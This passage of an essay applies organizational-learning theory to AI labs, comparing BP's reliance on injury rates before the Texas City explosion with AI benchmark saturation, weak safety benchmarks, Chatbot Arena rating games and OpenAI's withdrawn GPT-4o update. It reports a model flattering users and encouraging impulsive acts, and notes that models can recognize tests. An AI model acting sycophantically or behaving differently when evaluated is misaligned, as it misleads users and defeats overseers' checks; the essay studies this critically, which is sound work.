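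The third question tests whether a new belief affects what the company does. If the company announced that exam marks prove very little but then released its next model because the marks were good, only its espoused theory would have changed. A company can also change its conduct without changing its belief. If an insurer demanded that the model only prepare drafts for a lawyer, the company might comply while still thinking the exam was good enough. It would probably let the model advise clients again as soon as the insurer dropped the demand, whereas a company that had lost faith in the exam would be more likely to keep the restriction.

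The answers can differ, as they did at the *New York Times*. Some of its top managers gave up a specific assumption when they admitted that the new financial system had not reduced their rivalry. But the newspaper dropped the idea of adopting Argyris's reforms, so there is little sign that its conduct also changed.

None of the three questions covers whether a change was for the better. A hospital could examine its rule that doctors must put medication orders in writing, decide that spoken orders are accurate enough, and change its practice. That would be double-loop learning even if more patients then got the wrong dose. Some of the 24 improvements that Mazur and colleagues saw happened when doctors gave spoken orders although written ones were required. A nurse who refuses such an order upholds an existing rule and may well prevent an error. To judge whether a new goal is safer, researchers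 have to look separately at its likely effects.

### What outsiders can see of an AI lab

In the hospital, researchers could follow a nurse and see whether she reported a shortage. Outsiders can rarely observe staff this way at an AI lab. They mainly see what the lab publishes, such as its safety framework, its test reports and its explanations after something has gone wrong. The lab's staff write these documents knowing that customers, rivals and regulators will read them, so they are better evidence of the lab's espoused theory than of its theory-in-use.

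Caceres Auqui and Furlan think texts alone can't show a change in beliefs or conduct. They criticize a study that looked for double-loop learning in Facebook exchanges between citizens and a local government department. Their view seems too strict for AI labs, since some of the labs' documents record actions. Anyone can see that a lab has released or withdrawn a model, and compare the date with what the lab had promised. The third question is therefore often the easiest to answer from outside the lab.

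The first two questions are harder to answer because they concern people's reasons, which outsiders usually learn from the lab, often only afterwards. An explanation is more believable if the lab gave something up to act on it. Delaying a profitable launch because a test no longer seems trustworthy is better evidence of a changed assumption than adding a paragraph on the limits of testing. Timing also matters. If a lab loosens a safety rule a week after a rival does, competition may explain the change better than anything the lab learned from its tests.

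Outsiders may never hear that a lab's staff decided a test was worthless and abandoned a model that passed it, or that managers dismissed a serious doubt. A lack of published questioning is therefore weak evidence that nobody at the lab questioned its goals. Even full access to the lab's files might not settle the matter, because internal memos can mislead. The memos about Product X, for example, gave top managers the wrong impression of how bad things were.

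Surveys of lab staff would help, but they would share the weakness of other surveys. Akben and Coyne (2026), in *Measuring AI Leadership*, developed a questionnaire about how leaders behave in AI-enabled work. Its three items on "Critical Questioning of AI Assumptions" are part of a group about when to rely on AI in a particular situation. A manager who always double-checks a chatbot's figures might score well on them, but that would not show whether the leaders of an AI lab doubt that a passing score means a safe model. Researchers could write items about that doubt, but the leaders would probably answer with their espoused theory.

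Lab staff may describe their colleagues more reliably than themselves. Caceres Auqui and Furlan cite research in which people noticed the gap between words and actions more easily in teammates than in themselves. An interviewer could therefore ask an engineer what managers did the last time a bad test result threatened to delay a launch. That would probably reveal more than asking whether the lab takes the limits of its tests seriously.

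## BP's Texas City refinery: falling injury rates before an explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's staff reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a level of access that outsiders rarely get at an AI lab. They found that BP's managers had taken a low and falling injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe, even though many people had warned them that it wasn't.

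The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. Managers had known before the restart that the tower's level gauge was faulty. It showed the liquid falling when the liquid was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. It formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum that fed the stack.

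### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means containing hazardous material and energy so that a plant doesn't leak, burn or explode. It depends on things like pipe thickness, working alarms and operators who know what to do when something goes wrong.

BP judged safety mainly by injury rates, especially the recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries in a year, nearly all of them cuts and falls. Better handrails and stricter rules reduce the number to 10, so the rate falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Meanwhile, managers postpone repairs, which raises the chance of an explosion from 1% a year to 5%. There will probably still be no explosion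 that year, so the rate will reflect only the drop in cuts and falls.

The injury rate also left out deaths, because the federal formula excludes them, so the deaths of three workers at Texas City in 2004 did not affect it. In July 2004, after the first of those deaths and a $30 million fire, the site reported its best rate ever to a visiting BP executive. Before the explosion, its rate was a third of the industry average. The Texas Tribune found that the 15 deaths in 2005 are also missing from the federal count for the refining industry, because the victims were contractors.

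A company can be careful about falls and still neglect corroded pipes, so a low injury rate is not reliable evidence of process safety. After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The Baker Panel (2007) judged BP's management of personal safety relatively effective but found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of its US refineries. At Texas City, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004.

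The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. In 1990, after an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people, OSHA said it needed a different way to choose which plants to inspect. But from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, it conducted no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of oil refineries.

### The warnings and who received them

BP's managers had plenty of evidence besides the injury rates. In 2002 a new director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which executives in London also saw. The study found over 80 releases of oil and gas products in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident, though it rated the site's personal safety as excellent. A 2003 audit again found the equipment in poor condition. The director was disappointed because many of the findings had come up before.

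The accidents of 2004 made the danger harder to miss. In March, a pipe burst and caused the $30 million fire, a year after an inspector had recommended examining the piping. In May, a contractor died in a fall inside a tower, and in September, hot water and steam killed two workers. The refinery's process safety manager told plant managers in August that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. In September, BP's refining leaders saw a presentation that classed the site as high risk. In November, the refinery's leaders showed their supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work" and photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974.

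They also hired consultants, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. In January 2005 the consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. A contractor's manager told PBS (2010) that his safety manager had threatened to quit over conditions at the site. He persuaded him to stay for the last two weeks of the job, and both were still working there when the explosion happened.

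The refinery's leaders accepted the survey's findings and presented them to two BP vice presidents in February. On March 15 they warned in their business plan that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever."

These warnings were much blunter than the memos about Product X, and several reached senior executives. Some bad news was left out of reports to the top. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety but omitted the three major accidents at Texas City. The injury rate did its greatest harm, however, by reassuring executives who already knew about the problems. Those responsible for refining had heard enough to consider intervening further, but according to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment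 in refining, they held back because injury rates had improved.

When managers did respond, they mostly tried to change how people worked. They introduced programs to enforce safety rules and punish deliberate violations, and in 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of one another at work. Yet the refinery's leader had said that the two workers killed in September broke no rules. A check valve had hidden a leak, and the pipework gave them no way to test for it, so better discipline would not have saved them.

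BP also could have rejected its belief about injury rates years earlier. After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the company told the British regulator that such rates could "provide a false sense of security". Three of its engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the same lesson in 2004. Although this had become BP's espoused theory, its executives still acted on their earlier belief.

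### Budgets and bonuses

BP gave managers a financial reason to watch the injury rate. Costs counted for 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Until BP removed it in 2003, the formula had included a process safety measure, the share of tasks from audits and hazard reviews that staff had completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager noted that it had dropped since the measure was removed. Tight budgets may also have contributed to the drop. After the three deaths in 2004, a BP vice president raised the site's bonus scores.

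In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly did. Maintenance spending there had already fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999. For 2005, executives asked for another 25% cut, although the refinery had just made over $1 billion in profit, more than any other BP refinery. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep, and executives reversed less than half of it.

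An industry benchmark added to the pressure. Solomon Associates, a consulting firm, compared refineries on costs, staffing and reliability, but not on process safety. It found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, so managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap. However, much of the recent rise in spending had come from breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Solomon also ranked Texas City 79th out of 82 US refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment was ready to run. Managers could have concluded that spending was high because the refinery had neglected maintenance for years, but the benchmark made the spending look wasteful.

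The survey consultants also noticed that injuries counted against a manager immediately, while the effects of skipped maintenance might appear "on someone else's watch". The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could reasonably expect to leave before those effects appeared.

### New process safety indicators

The Baker Panel recommended that BP use both lagging and leading indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as leaks. Leading indicators show whether safeguards are in order, such as the number of overdue equipment inspections. In 2006 a committee of BP's board began monitoring six such figures across the company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard set of indicators for the whole industry. The institute published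 one in April 2010, with four tiers running from major releases down to lapses in routine safety work.

New indicators alone were unlikely to be enough, because BP already had some. In 2003 its safety staff told the same board committee that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but their report the following year included neither. The refineries kept collecting the figures, and executives could see that leaks at Texas City rose 52% between 2002 and 2004. The increase changed little because executives still judged safety by injuries.

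Process safety indicators can mislead too. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, so an executive watching that figure instead of the injury rate would still have seen an improvement. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported zero overdue inspections in almost every year, but the Baker Panel's consultants found overdue inspections on several vessels and many pipes when they visited.

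BP assumed that a low injury rate meant a safe refinery, and that executives could tell from a few figures whether a refinery was safe. Better indicators correct the first assumption but may not correct the second. The investigators also recommended a board member with experience of refinery operations, a way for workers to report incidents without fear of retaliation, and an outside monitor for at least five years. These measures challenge the second assumption because they would give executives information that a table of indicators leaves out.

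Others in the industry still cited low injury rates as evidence of safety after the explosion. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that the union found that 90% of the 51 refineries responding to a survey had at least one hazard like those at Texas City. An adviser at the American Petroleum Institute disputed that there was an industrywide problem, pointing out that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. The Chemical Safety Board had asked the institute to help write the new indicators.

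AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the agency had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by April 2025, but the effect on safety is less clear. The Texas Tribune and the *Houston Chronicle* counted at least 64 deaths at US refineries in the decade before the explosion and at least 58 in the decade after. These totals are a poor measure of process safety because they include every kind of fatal accident, but they show little sign of major improvement.

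### Deepwater Horizon

The Baker Panel had examined only BP's refineries, so the company's drilling business is a harder test of what it learned. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. Chemical Safety Board investigators concluded in 2012 that both companies had paid too much attention to such injuries and too little to indicators of major accidents, and that neither had effectively learned the lessons of Texas City.

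A shortage of indicators can't fully explain this. BP's board committee had been following its six process safety figures for about four years. In 2003, BP's safety staff named exploration and production, the division that later drilled Macondo, as one of the few that already used leading indicators. Yet people on the rig that day were still celebrating an injury record.

BP's divisions largely ran themselves, so refining may have learned something that drilling did not. Even in refining, the lesson may not have lasted. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the agency referred to Texas City when it investigated a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The Baker Panel had reported that Toledo had 99 leaks in 2005, over five times as many as any of the Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting refineries.

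### The three questions and the comparison with AI

By 2004, some BP engineers had examined and rejected the assumption that a low injury rate means a safe refinery. The company's refining executives seem to have rejected it only after the explosion, and Deepwater Horizon suggests that the change did not extend to drilling. In refining, BP restricted where its sites could put occupied trailers, and overdue inspections at Texas City fell to 133 by the end of 2005. Outside pressure may explain part of these changes, since OSHA had just fined the company a record $21 million. At best, BP achieved double-loop learning in one division, five years after Grangemouth and after the explosion had killed 15 people.

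AI labs could make BP's mistake if they judged a model by how often it gives rude or harmful answers to ordinary requests. Such failures are common enough to count, and developers can reduce them with each new version. But the rate may be weak evidence of whether the model would escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A lab's leaders could take comfort from a falling rate despite blunt warnings from their staff, as BP's executives did.

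Unlike BP, which used minor injuries to judge a different kind of danger, the labs test directly for some catastrophic abilities, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. But the labs are worse off in other ways. Engineers know how a thin pipe bursts, so they can explain why an overdue inspection matters. Nobody understands a model's behavior nearly as well, and a model, unlike a pipe, can recognize a test. So even a lab that measures the right danger has less reason to trust a good result than a refinery manager whose inspections are all up to date.

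## How AI researchers respond when a benchmark stops working

AI researchers drop a failing measure much faster than BP, which kept judging its refineries by injury rates for years after its own engineers had warned against it. When models score too high on a benchmark for it to distinguish between them, which is called saturation, researchers usually have a harder one ready. It is less clear whether they also reconsider what the old benchmark was supposed to show.

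### How benchmarks came to organize AI research

For its first thirty years, AI research had no agreed way of telling good work from bad. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers, describes rival camps that disagreed about whether to imitate the brain, model the mind or rely on formal logic. Researchers tested their ideas on puzzles and other toy problems, but success on these rarely carried over to harder problems. Their main funder, the US defense research agency DARPA, gave a few famous scientists millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so they relied partly on how nervous the presenters looked. By the late 1980s, the field had broken so many promises that its funding dried up.

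In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a speech recognition contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never seen, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. DARPA held the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

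The contest worked because a single score made the teams' results comparable without requiring them to agree on a theory of language. Anyone with an unfashionable idea could win by getting more words right. Other fields of AI soon copied the format. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists its usual parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split between training and evaluation, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that benchmarks worked even though machine learning researchers put their evaluation data on the internet. Statisticians would have locked the data away, because developers who keep seeing their test results can fit their models to the test.

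Adopting benchmarks was a case of double-loop learning. Many researchers who had wanted to understand intelligence now aimed for accuracy on tasks that mattered to the military and industry, and they changed how they worked as a result. But DARPA brought about this change by controlling the money, and no test result prompted it. Within the contests, the goal stayed fixed. People knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, since it ignored meaning and gave vital and trivial words the same weight. The contests could show that statistical methods raised the count more than rules did, but they couldn't show whether researchers should be pursuing a higher count.

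Benchmarks later helped to narrow the field. Until about 2012, several families of methods competed, and researchers also valued simplicity and efficiency. Many papers plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, which favored methods that could learn from few examples. Then large neural networks began to win, and tables of accuracy scores largely replaced those plots. Publications on neural networks soared after 2013, while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson partly blame the benchmarks, because if a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly modify the current record holder. They also point to graphics chips, huge datasets and the money of large technology companies, and a history like theirs can't measure how much each contributed. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are so opaque that researchers found it harder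 to judge them by anything except their scores.

### A succession of harder tests

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers moved to new kinds of benchmarks as models mastered the old ones. Early benchmarks covered a single task, such as labeling images, or a few language tasks. Researchers then moved to broad exams, and later to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by fixing software or using websites, and tests drawn from professional work.

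The exams show how a benchmark's meaning can shift without anyone deciding to change it. MMLU, published in 2021, covers a wide range of academic subjects. GPQA followed in 2024, with 448 harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) reports that even experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Some models soon did better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) lists the GPQA scores that developers reported for 18 models released in 2024 and 2025, which range from 28% for Mistral-Nemo to 77.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. By 2025 researchers had published a still harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam.

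GPQA was designed for safety research, to provide questions difficult enough for experiments on how people can get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Developers instead cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues object that the scores mostly support a much narrower claim, that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences. When developers adopted the new benchmark, they seem to have assumed, without much examination, that its scores measure reasoning.

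The move from exam-style benchmarks to agent benchmarks involved more rethinking. Some researchers stopped assuming that a model that can answer questions about programming can also do the work, so they now test whether it can repair software.

Barres and colleagues think the rethinking didn't go far enough. Designers keep making tasks harder, but they still give the model a clear goal, the information it needs and permission to act. In a real company, a simple job can be hard for other reasons. After a merger, someone in human resources may have to work out employees' official start dates before a deadline, using conflicting information from a handbook, a merger agreement and an outside consultant, some of it confidential. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118, or 23%, claimed to cover any difficulty of this kind. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI labs with data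 and tests, so they may gain from demand for new benchmarks. Their count is still believable because it relies on what the benchmarks' creators claimed, and creators have little reason to understate what their benchmarks cover.

Saturation doesn't always mean that a benchmark was bad. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found more saturation among older and more widely cited ones. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, the private ones should have been less saturated, so models may have learned to do the tasks. But only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter.

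### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, moved further away from the exam format. Multiple-choice questions are not much like the requests people make of a chatbot. On the Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength, much as chess ratings do. Users keep bringing new requests, so the Arena can't saturate the way a fixed exam does.

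Companies could still raise their ratings without building better models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests from between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

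To see how much luck could add to a model's rating, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. That gap was within the margin of error, so it reflects chance. Two slightly different versions of a larger model ended up 38 points apart, with nine models in between. A company that can choose which result to publish can present a lucky rating as evidence of a better model.

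The contests also give developers real users' requests to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A model may therefore earn part of a high rating just by learning what Arena voters like.

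Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and other people can check most of their numbers. They recommended that the Arena publish every score, limit private versions and treat all developers alike. These reforms would make the rankings fairer, but the rankings would still rest on the assumption that the answer a user prefers is the better answer.

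### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never showed it, but a lab that picks a published benchmark will often have to take its validity on trust.

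In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were the same, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Three common bias tests had much weaker correlations, between −0.37 and 0.33.

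A lab can build a larger model, score higher on a test like TruthfulQA and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. The progress may be partly real, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, but the lab would probably have got the same improvement without doing any safety work. How closely a safety score tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the scoring rule. On the same questions, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20.

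Later researchers found that safety benchmarks also give conflicting results. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, results should be similar across tests of the same ability but not across tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be poor tests, or the labels may cover several distinct things, and correlations alone can't show which. Either way, a lab can learn little from a good result on one benchmark about how its model would do on another.

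Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among safety tests for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, because the scoring rule gives no direct credit for recognizing a harmless record. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm but recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm may be incompetence, since an agent that tries a harmful task and fails gets a better safety score than one that completes it.

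Small samples make such comparisons unreliable. Wang and colleagues first saw a trade-off between the two tests among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

### Expiry dates for benchmarks

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies Argyris's distinction to these failures. It classes replacing a saturated benchmark with a better one as single-loop learning, and asking what the saturation reveals about the whole system of oversight as double-loop learning. For example, OpenAI disclosed that material from several benchmarks had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. The usual remedy is to keep the next set of questions secret. Gasser and colleagues would also treat the leak as evidence of how quickly competing labs absorb the tests meant to check them.

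They compare the situation to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images in 1990 were blurred. The contractor had tested the mirror before launch with a badly calibrated instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check. More tests with the same instrument would only have made everyone more confident that the mirror was fine.

Gasser and colleagues mainly propose that every major evaluation framework have an expiry date. After that date, a benchmark would no longer count unless somebody had shown that it still measured what it was meant to measure. Until then, independent reviewers would watch for warning signs, such as sudden saturation, top models bunching together, or scores that rise while results in real use do not. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, and separate measures instead of one combined score.

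An expiry date could also weaken the defensive routines that protect a doubtful safety test. The people who want to keep the test would have to justify it, so nobody would need to accuse a colleague of a mistake.

But reviewers would need something to check the benchmark against. The best evidence would be how models behave in use, but Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST that found monitoring after release was still underdeveloped. Without that evidence, reviewers might only ask whether a benchmark was still difficult and order a harder one on schedule, which would be single-loop learning. The essay gives no example of expiry dates working for AI benchmarks.

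Gasser and colleagues also exaggerate when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Models may recognize a test without being told, but people at the labs still choose the rewards in training and decide what to release. Because people make these decisions, the choice of reviewers matters too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that more reliable benchmarks won't be enough while the people who set the tests also build the systems and profit from them.

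Researchers can also reject an old assumption and then build it into their new tests. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) examines a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues, who complain that today's models learn almost nothing after release. They propose a system that would keep learning from experience, with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting and a third that decides when to use each. Yet according to Kalaitzidis, they would still judge it by its results on set tasks, such as whether it learns as fast as a person. A conventional model with enough training on similar tasks might also pass, and the test could not distinguish the two.

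Kalaitzidis recommends that researchers state exactly what ability they are claiming before they build a test, and then ask whether a system without that ability could pass. Labs could easily adapt this to safety by asking whether a dangerous model could pass their safety tests. R-Judge's scoring rule would fail this check, since a program that makes no judgments can outscore real models. The method has little evidence behind it so far. Kalaitzidis demonstrates it on only one proposal, and accepts that it should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in new conditions equally well.

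### Beliefs that benchmarks have overturned

Benchmarks have also changed people's minds when argument had not. By the early 2000s, neural networks had fallen out of favor because they were slow and difficult to train. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled images, with an error rate over 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but it was far larger. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled that there had been "a lot of stigma" around the approach, and that minds started to change only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. He thought the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. That is a guess, but the surge in publications after 2013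 is consistent with it.

Ren and colleagues discuss the argument that smarter AI systems will naturally behave more ethically. One safety benchmark in their study measured sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers. More capable chat models did worse on it, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and safety. This result gave people who expected sycophancy to disappear as models improved good reason to reconsider.

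Both beliefs were easy to test because they predicted a score. If neural networks were a dead end, AlexNet should have lost, and if smarter models behaved better, they should have been less sycophantic. The belief that a good safety score means a safe model is harder to test, because every good score seems to confirm it. Researchers have to check the score against another measurement, as Ren and colleagues did when they compared safety scores with measures of ability. Their study also helped start a line of research, and both Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues build on it.

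Companies have been slower to act on the results. In 2024 Ren and colleagues warned about some of the questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark. Its creators had included these questions only for comparison, and scores on them mostly tracked general ability, with a correlation of 0.77. Google DeepMind had reported these scores as a measure of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a new model.

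## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update's test results were good, but OpenAI went ahead even though some of its own testers thought the new version behaved oddly. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic. The model praised users excessively, and OpenAI admitted that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

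OpenAI explained the decision on May 2, in the same post that describes its release checks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of what they said differs from OpenAI's account.

### What each check showed

OpenAI first checked the update with offline evaluations. Its engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The update generally looked good, even on tests of behavior. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

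Expert testers then tried the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard that the warning was more definite. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the candidate was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the team named the problem on Slack but not in its formal testing. But if OpenAI's managers had read the channel, the company publicly described the warning as vaguer than it was.

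The safety evaluations did not stop the update either. They mostly concerned malicious users, but a flattering model can harm users who have done nothing wrong.

Finally, OpenAI tested the candidate on a small number of users. Four employees said these users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day. But such a trial detects flattery poorly because it relies on the judgment of the people being flattered. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain until the business fails.

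### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

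Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. But if better memory lets the model personalize its praise, and this raises the flattering answer's user rating to 10, that answer wins by 7.2 to 7.1, and training makes answers like it more common. Neither adding user ratings nor improving memory would have changed the winner alone. Without the ratings, the honest answer would win by 8 to 6 however much users enjoyed the praise.

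OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so it could easily miss an effect that appears only in combination. The April update changed both memory and the use of feedback. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually, and its early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had no evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in general.

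In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes a further suggestion from the AI researcher John Schulman, that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a request also judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Someone judging an answer about another person's business plan would have less reason to reward praise.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's managers knew that the testers' concerns conflicted with the metrics. They considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

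OpenAI's stated goal was sound. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had already written in the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, that ChatGPT "exists to help the user, not flatter them". That was the company's espoused theory, but its theory-in-use, as far as one decision can reveal it, was that a model was ready if it scored well and users liked it.

The testers expressed their doubts, and the people in charge considered them but trusted the figures more, so nobody needed to hide bad news for this to happen. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and thinks AI researchers are deeply inclined to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. This fits Argyris's account of local and distant information better than his account of defensive routines.

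Commercial pressure may have influenced which metrics mattered to OpenAI. Some staff objected in early 2023 when the company started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, but by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Lambert doubts that OpenAI was deliberately chasing engagement. People who train models' behavior at several labs told him they didn't think about retaining users at all. They could be right about their own work even if product managers then chose among their models partly by how many users returned.

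Competition explains the timing of the launch less well. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not plan to announce it proactively, so a week's delay to investigate the testers' doubts would probably have done the company little harm.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

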